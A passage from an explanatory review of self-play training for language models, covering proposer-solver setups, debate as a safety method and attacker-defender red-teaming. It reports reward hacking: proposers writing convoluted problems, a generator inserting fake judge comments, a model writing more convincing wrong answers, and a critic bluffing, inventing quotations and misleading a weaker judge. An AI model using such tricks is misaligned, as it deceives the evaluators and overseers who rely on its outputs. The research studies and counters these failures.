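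In SPIRAL, by contrast, self-play beat imitation of the same teacher. The choice of benchmarks explains part of the difference. GameSmith's benchmarks include logic puzzles and tasks such as tracking shuffled objects, on which imitation gained 19 to 29 points. On GameSmith's mathematics benchmarks, imitating play of SPIRAL's three games gained only 7 points. GameSmith also applied self-play after imitation, when there was less left to gain. The most likely explanation is that self-play mostly brings out reasoning that a base model can nearly do already, and that copying a stronger model does this faster. If so, self-play matters most for the strongest models, which have no stronger model to copy.

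### Models that write their own problems

A game's result is hard to fake, but tic-tac-toe is very different from the problems people want solved. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one model as both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which tries to answer them. Each problem involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from examples and a description. Python supplies the correct answers and is also used to reject programs that produce errors, use certain unsafe packages or give different outputs when run twice.

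The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is right. The proposer's reward depends on $s$, the share of attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, $s=0.25$ and the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. Seven successes give it 0.125, and eight or none give it nothing. A single success gives the highest reward, 0.875, but the proposer cannot reliably aim for that, because the solver will often fail all eight attempts at a problem that hard. If each of the eight attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^8$, which is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, meaning the solver gets the problem right about one time in four.

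This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's combined average on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although every practice problem was about code. Larger models gained more. Training the proposer contributed little, however. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, another 7B model averaged 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both roles, though the proposer still changed because it shares its weights with the solver.

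Later systems select problems in much the same way. For example, *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) keeps only problems that the solver gets right on some attempts but not all, and removes duplicates.

### Why the training stalls

Proposer-solver systems often improve quickly and then stop. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, attribute this to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward by exploiting errors in how it is computed, without doing the task better. A reward formula approximates what its designer wants. It works for the behaviour the designer had in mind, but training reinforces whatever scores highest, and longer training uncovers more high-scoring behaviour that nobody anticipated. Here the designer wants problems that teach the solver something useful, but the formula measures only how often the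 solver fails.

Bailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. A proposer read a theorem that the solver had not yet proved and wrote an easier, related one. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate, its statements became convoluted. Over 80% of their conclusions joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% for the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver proved many of these statements, but the practice helped it little with the original theorems.

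The remedy was a third role, the Guide, filled by a frozen copy of the starting model. The Guide rates each new problem for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved theorem, and this rating multiplies the proposer's reward. After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the 7B model had proved more of the theorems than a 671B model from the same family did in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the 7B model, which had trained on the same theorems. Self-play also outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on those theorems, which is a fairer comparison. It proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never proved.

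The Guide accounts for only part of the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and project a final solve rate of 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, though they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. When they removed the Guide and also stopped showing the proposer the unsolved theorems, the advantage disappeared. Freezing the proposer avoided the drift towards convoluted problems, but the solver soon learned to solve everything the proposer could write.

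A solver can also stall training by becoming too predictable. Under one common training rule, its attempts at a problem became so alike that either nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer when training on a problem would shift the solver's weights in the same direction as training on a reference problem, rather than rewarding it for difficulty.

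In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that filtering the problems matters more than choosing the reward. Their filter admits a Python program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. They rewarded the solver either for predicting the program's real output or for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question, which doesn't require knowing the real output. They also varied the proposer's reward, so some entries in the table are ranges. The toy language has 15 operations, and every valid program in it has exactly one output.

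| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, toy language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correct output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Correct output | Off | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

With the filter on, the model learned even when it was rewarded only for agreement among its answers. Without the filter, programs whose output varies from run to run filled the training pool, and every Python version's performance ended far below its starting level. Even a reward for the correct output became uninformative, and under the agreement reward the solver could earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

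The toy language is an exception to the claim that no reward is enough without a filter. There, a solver rewarded for correct outputs stayed near its starting accuracy, while one rewarded for agreement fell well below it. So the choice of reward matters a good deal when the problems are unambiguous.

A filter that admits some bad programs can also appear safe until it admits too many. In Python runs with the agreement reward, accuracy was 0.65 when the filter admitted 20% of the bad programs, close to the 0.67 with a strict filter, but fell to 0.004 when it admitted 40%.

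The two diagnoses are compatible because Pu and colleagues explain collapse, in which a model ends up worse than it began, while Bailey and colleagues explain why a model stops improving. Lean already acts as a filter because it accepts only valid proofs, yet the proposer still drifted towards useless problems. In Python, the strict filter prevented collapse, but learning still stopped late in training, when fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems qualified. The plateau in Lean had a different cause, since the proposer without a Guide produced more solvable problems than before, but of the wrong kind. Pu and colleagues suggest combining their filter with the Guide.

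### A model as its own judge

All of these systems train on problems whose answers a program can check. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), without such a program the proposer cannot reliably estimate how hard its problems are and tends to write familiar ones. An obvious substitute is to let the model judge its own answers.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether a model could improve by training on its own judgments, using a set of grade-school mathematics problems called GSM8K. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question and judged each one without seeing the correct answer. Training then raised the probability of the accepted answers relative to the rejected ones. Zhou also checked the answers against the correct ones, but did not use the results in training. After two rounds, the model had learned to write more convincing wrong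 answers, with the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rising from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20.

Several controls suggest that rewarding the judge's verdict widened the gap between pass rate and accuracy. When Zhou kept the training method but rewarded answers that matched the true ones, the gap barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 0.03. Judges that had played no part in training also accepted more wrong answers. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, all of which had to approve, accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Training against the panel's verdict made its judgements even worse. With a Gemma model as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs.

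The size of the effect depends on an artificial restriction. Zhou turned off the model's extended reasoning and made it reply in a short fixed format, which kept accuracy near 0.2. If $a$ is the accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate}-a=(1-a)f-am$$

The gap therefore cannot exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong. With reasoning switched on, accuracy was 0.76 to 0.88 and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13.

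The gap returns on harder problems even without the restriction. On programming tasks, Qwen3-1.7B could reason freely but still got most problems wrong. Zhou did no training here and instead picked the program the judge rated highest. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of one widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

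The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. When told to recompute the solution before giving its verdict, it still accepted 72% of the wrong GSM8K answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the other answer throughout. Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the answer and accepts only a match. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The stricter reward stopped the reward hacking, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

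These results also show that filtering problems is not enough to make a judge's verdict work as a reward. The verdict failed on GSM8K, whose questions are already clear and have definite answers. The agreement reward that worked for Pu and colleagues compared answers the model had produced separately, while Zhou's judge saw the answer it was grading and was influenced by it.

Committing to an answer first helps only a judge that can solve the problem. The model that got 20% of the GSM8K questions right in the restricted format solved 93% when acting as the judge. On the programming tasks, writing its own solution first cut an 8B judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23, but increased the 1.7B judge's from 0.59 to 0.64. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most advice. One proposal for questions that a judge cannot answer alone is debate, in which a second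 model argues against the answer.

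## Does self-play make language models more truthful and safer?

Debate helps a human judge by rewarding a second model for finding fault with the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training a model by self-play on a zero-sum game. Two copies of the model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information.

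Suppose two copies debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't need a full comparison, because a strong opponent would have raised any objection that mattered more.

In principle, this can settle questions far too big for the judge to check. Suppose Alice says how many of the first 1,048,576 whole numbers are prime, and must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. They then split that half in the same way. After 20 halvings a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

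More generally, let $H(q,x,y)=1$ if the judge sides with Alice after question $q$, her statement $x$ and Bob's reply $y$. Alice can force a win when

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

which means that she has a statement no reply can defeat. Longer debates add more alternating moves. Irving and colleagues showed that, with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge can settle only problems whose answers are easy to check.

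The proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power and assumes a judge who applies a fixed rule without error. With real models and people, the proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, both players would tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, and self-play could find such an equilibrium and stay near it. They recognised that training might instead be unstable. The models could learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then start losing to them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption about computing power by describing debates that the player with the correct answer can win using limited computation, though training might still not find the winning strategy.

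Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train models, arguing that a model's incentives are hard to repair afterward. A model trained this way learns to give answers that would survive a debate, so users usually need only its opening answer. Many later studies instead had already-trained models debate each other.

### Hearing both sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first positive result from training debaters. Two copies of Llama3-8B defended different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer. The training did not reward correct verdicts, but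 the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points ($p<10^{-6}$).

Arnesen and colleagues also trained models to persuade the judge with no opponent. These models became more persuasive too, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the lone persuaders mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' skill also carried over to a different judge much better than the lone persuaders' did.

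There was little sign that refuting the other side caused the benefit. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one persuader and 77% with a debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read speeches for both answers by writers who had never seen each other's arguments. Replying to an opponent therefore accounts for at most about 2 points of the 9-point gain. The experiment supports letting a judge hear both sides more than it supports the claim about lies. Because each debater was assigned a side, one copy always had to defend a wrong answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether training makes a model choose true answers.

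### A critic for the judge

In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. A generator from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and a critic then argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is the judge. It reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is its share of the votes and the critic's is the remaining share, so six votes out of eight for the generator give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One network plays both roles, so training in either role changes the same weights, while the judge's weights stay fixed.

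Kenton and colleagues compared this with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training on the true answers, which gives roughly the best achievable score.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but notes that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

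The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. The generator learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the truth for much longer. This matters because a developer who doesn't have the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

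Slower training may explain part of this. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator, so the generator had less opportunity to learn tricks by any given step. The published comparison does not separate this effect from the critic's effect.

As in SPIRAL, a steady win rate could not show whether the players were still learning, so Kenton and colleagues used cross-play, matching generators and critics from slightly earlier and later points in training. Against the same critic, later generators won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Critics improved until about 25%, and there was no clear cycling. Pairing neighbouring versions alone cannot distinguish progress from a slow cycle, but accuracy rose over the same period, which suggests progress.

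In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words. Its verdicts were then most reliable when the generator could answer the critic, less reliable with a critic alone, and least reliable with neither. With the extra round for the generator's answer, the generator nearly matched the accuracy it had reached under the stronger judge. The stronger judge gained nothing from the extra round in preliminary tests. The players' arguments were less encouraging, as the critic often bluffed or invented quotations and the generator replied with emphatic accusations.

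The main runs also depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer replies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, add that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Kenton and colleagues consider this the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players. A drawback of the limit is that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

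Instructing the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, as its instructions required, but by the end it rarely did. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this, comparing the critic to a lawyer who argues one side whatever the truth, and they keep only the generator's first answer after training. But because the two roles share weights, the same training that makes the model's answers more accurate also rewards it for misleading criticism. Whether the model also becomes misleading in other settings is an open question.

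In a further experiment directly relevant to the claim about lies, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and used the true answers to train only the critic. The critic learned fairly well when rewarded for judging whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The model could apparently recognise the truth more easily than it could persuade the judge of it.

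### When the critic misleads the judge

In a concurrent experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, but their result was less favourable. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator's answers improved, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

Both can happen at once because the generator only needs correct solutions to be accepted more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. The judge is then wrong about most correct solutions, but it still accepts 20% of them, four times the 5% rate for wrong ones.

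Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues used an easier set that their model could mostly solve before training, and limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), apparently to make the task harder. When most solutions are already correct, a critic must mislead the judge to earn much of its reward. The DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models. But their critic also came to dominate when it could write at any length, so limiting the critic's length may matter as much as the choice of problems.

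It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* approximates training by sampling several responses and keeping the best. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy in that work, but optimising the critic added little.

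These experiments all used AI judges, but the original proposal used a human judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people and language models choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while hearing from a single persuader did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The study did not train any models. People's accuracy after debate was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so human judges would still provide a noisy reward.

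### Prover-estimator debate

An honest debater may be unable to refute a false claim if its opponent splits the claim into many parts and hides the error in one that is too hard to check. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, aims to prevent this. A prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the one whose probability seems most wrong, and the process repeats on that part until a claim is simple enough for a trusted checker. In theory, if the estimator's probabilities are accurate, a dishonest prover loses on average.

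Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the method on reading questions with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike the DeepMind team, they gave the two roles separate weights, and larger language models acting as the checker supplied the correct labels. They trained the estimator to reduce

$$(y-p)^2$$

where $p$ is its stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25. In the sample debate they print, the estimator's answers all stayed near 0.5. Over training, its accuracy hovered around 60% with no clear trend, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. Many of the smaller claims also had little to do with the original one.

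Guan and Hou describe this as a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, and say the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Because the players mainly failed to learn, the results are little evidence of whether a skilled prover could hide an error. Guan and Hou did not test that, and they do not think their results refute the theory.

### Attackers and defenders

Self-play can also train a model to resist people who try to get harmful answers from it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to disguise it, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. The defender replies, and a separate classifier labels the request and the reply. With $h$ as the reward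 for avoiding harm and $c$ as the reward for refusing only when appropriate, the defender's reward is:

| Request | Reply | Defender's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Refusal | $h+c$ |
| Harmful | Safe reply without a refusal | $h-c$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-h-c$ |
| Harmless | Safe answer | $h+c$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $h-c$ |

The attacker's reward from the game is the exact opposite of the defender's. The harmless requests and the $c$ term stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. Additional, smaller rewards encourage both roles to reason in a set format and encourage the attacker to preserve the intent of the original request.

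Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. In their simplified game, an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and refusal is always safe. If an equilibrium defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, giving the defender an average score of −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

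The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only what the reward model scores as safe. For models that choose their replies at random, as language models usually do, the argument guarantees only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0, so good replies could offset an occasional unsafe one.

The method reduced harmful answers but did not eliminate them. On disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 74% of the time before self-play training and 37% afterwards. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, reduced the figure to 51%. The self-play model still answered 97% of harmless requests written to look suspicious, down from 99%. Attacks spread over several turns still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against the three trained Qwen models. Judges not used in training also found improvements,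 so the gains do not come only from exploiting the training classifier's errors.

An evolving defender also kept the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe. Their system, AdvGame, trains a separate model for each role. It also drops the zero-sum reward, under which an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender gives a helpful answer to a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The judge compares two replies and picks the better one rather than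 scoring each separately.

Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Like WildJailbreak, HarmBench and DAN contain harmful requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. Lower numbers in the table are better, except in the two rows on harmless requests.

| Test | Model | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench, harmful answers | Qwen | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
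| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | Qwen | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN, harmful answers | Qwen | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | Qwen | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| HarmBench, harmful answers | Llama | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | Llama | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN, harmful answers | Llama | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | Llama | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

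AdvGame was clearly safer on Qwen. On Llama, its lead was smaller and it did worse on DAN. Both methods also made Llama refuse far more harmless requests on WildJailbreak.

Separating the two players explains only part of AdvGame's lead. A version with separate players but individually scored replies, which is closer to Self-RedTeam, gave harmful answers to 22.3% of the WildJailbreak requests on Qwen. When Paulus and colleagues kept their full method but stopped the attacker from improving, the rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. It rose to 30.8% when the judge scored replies individually, and to 49.5% when they generated the training replies with the latest models instead of a running average of past ones. Stopping the attacker from improving thus did less harm than either of the other two changes. AdvGame also used much more computing power. Its runs took up to 48 hours on 16 processors, while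 Self-RedTeam's took two to four hours on four of the same type.
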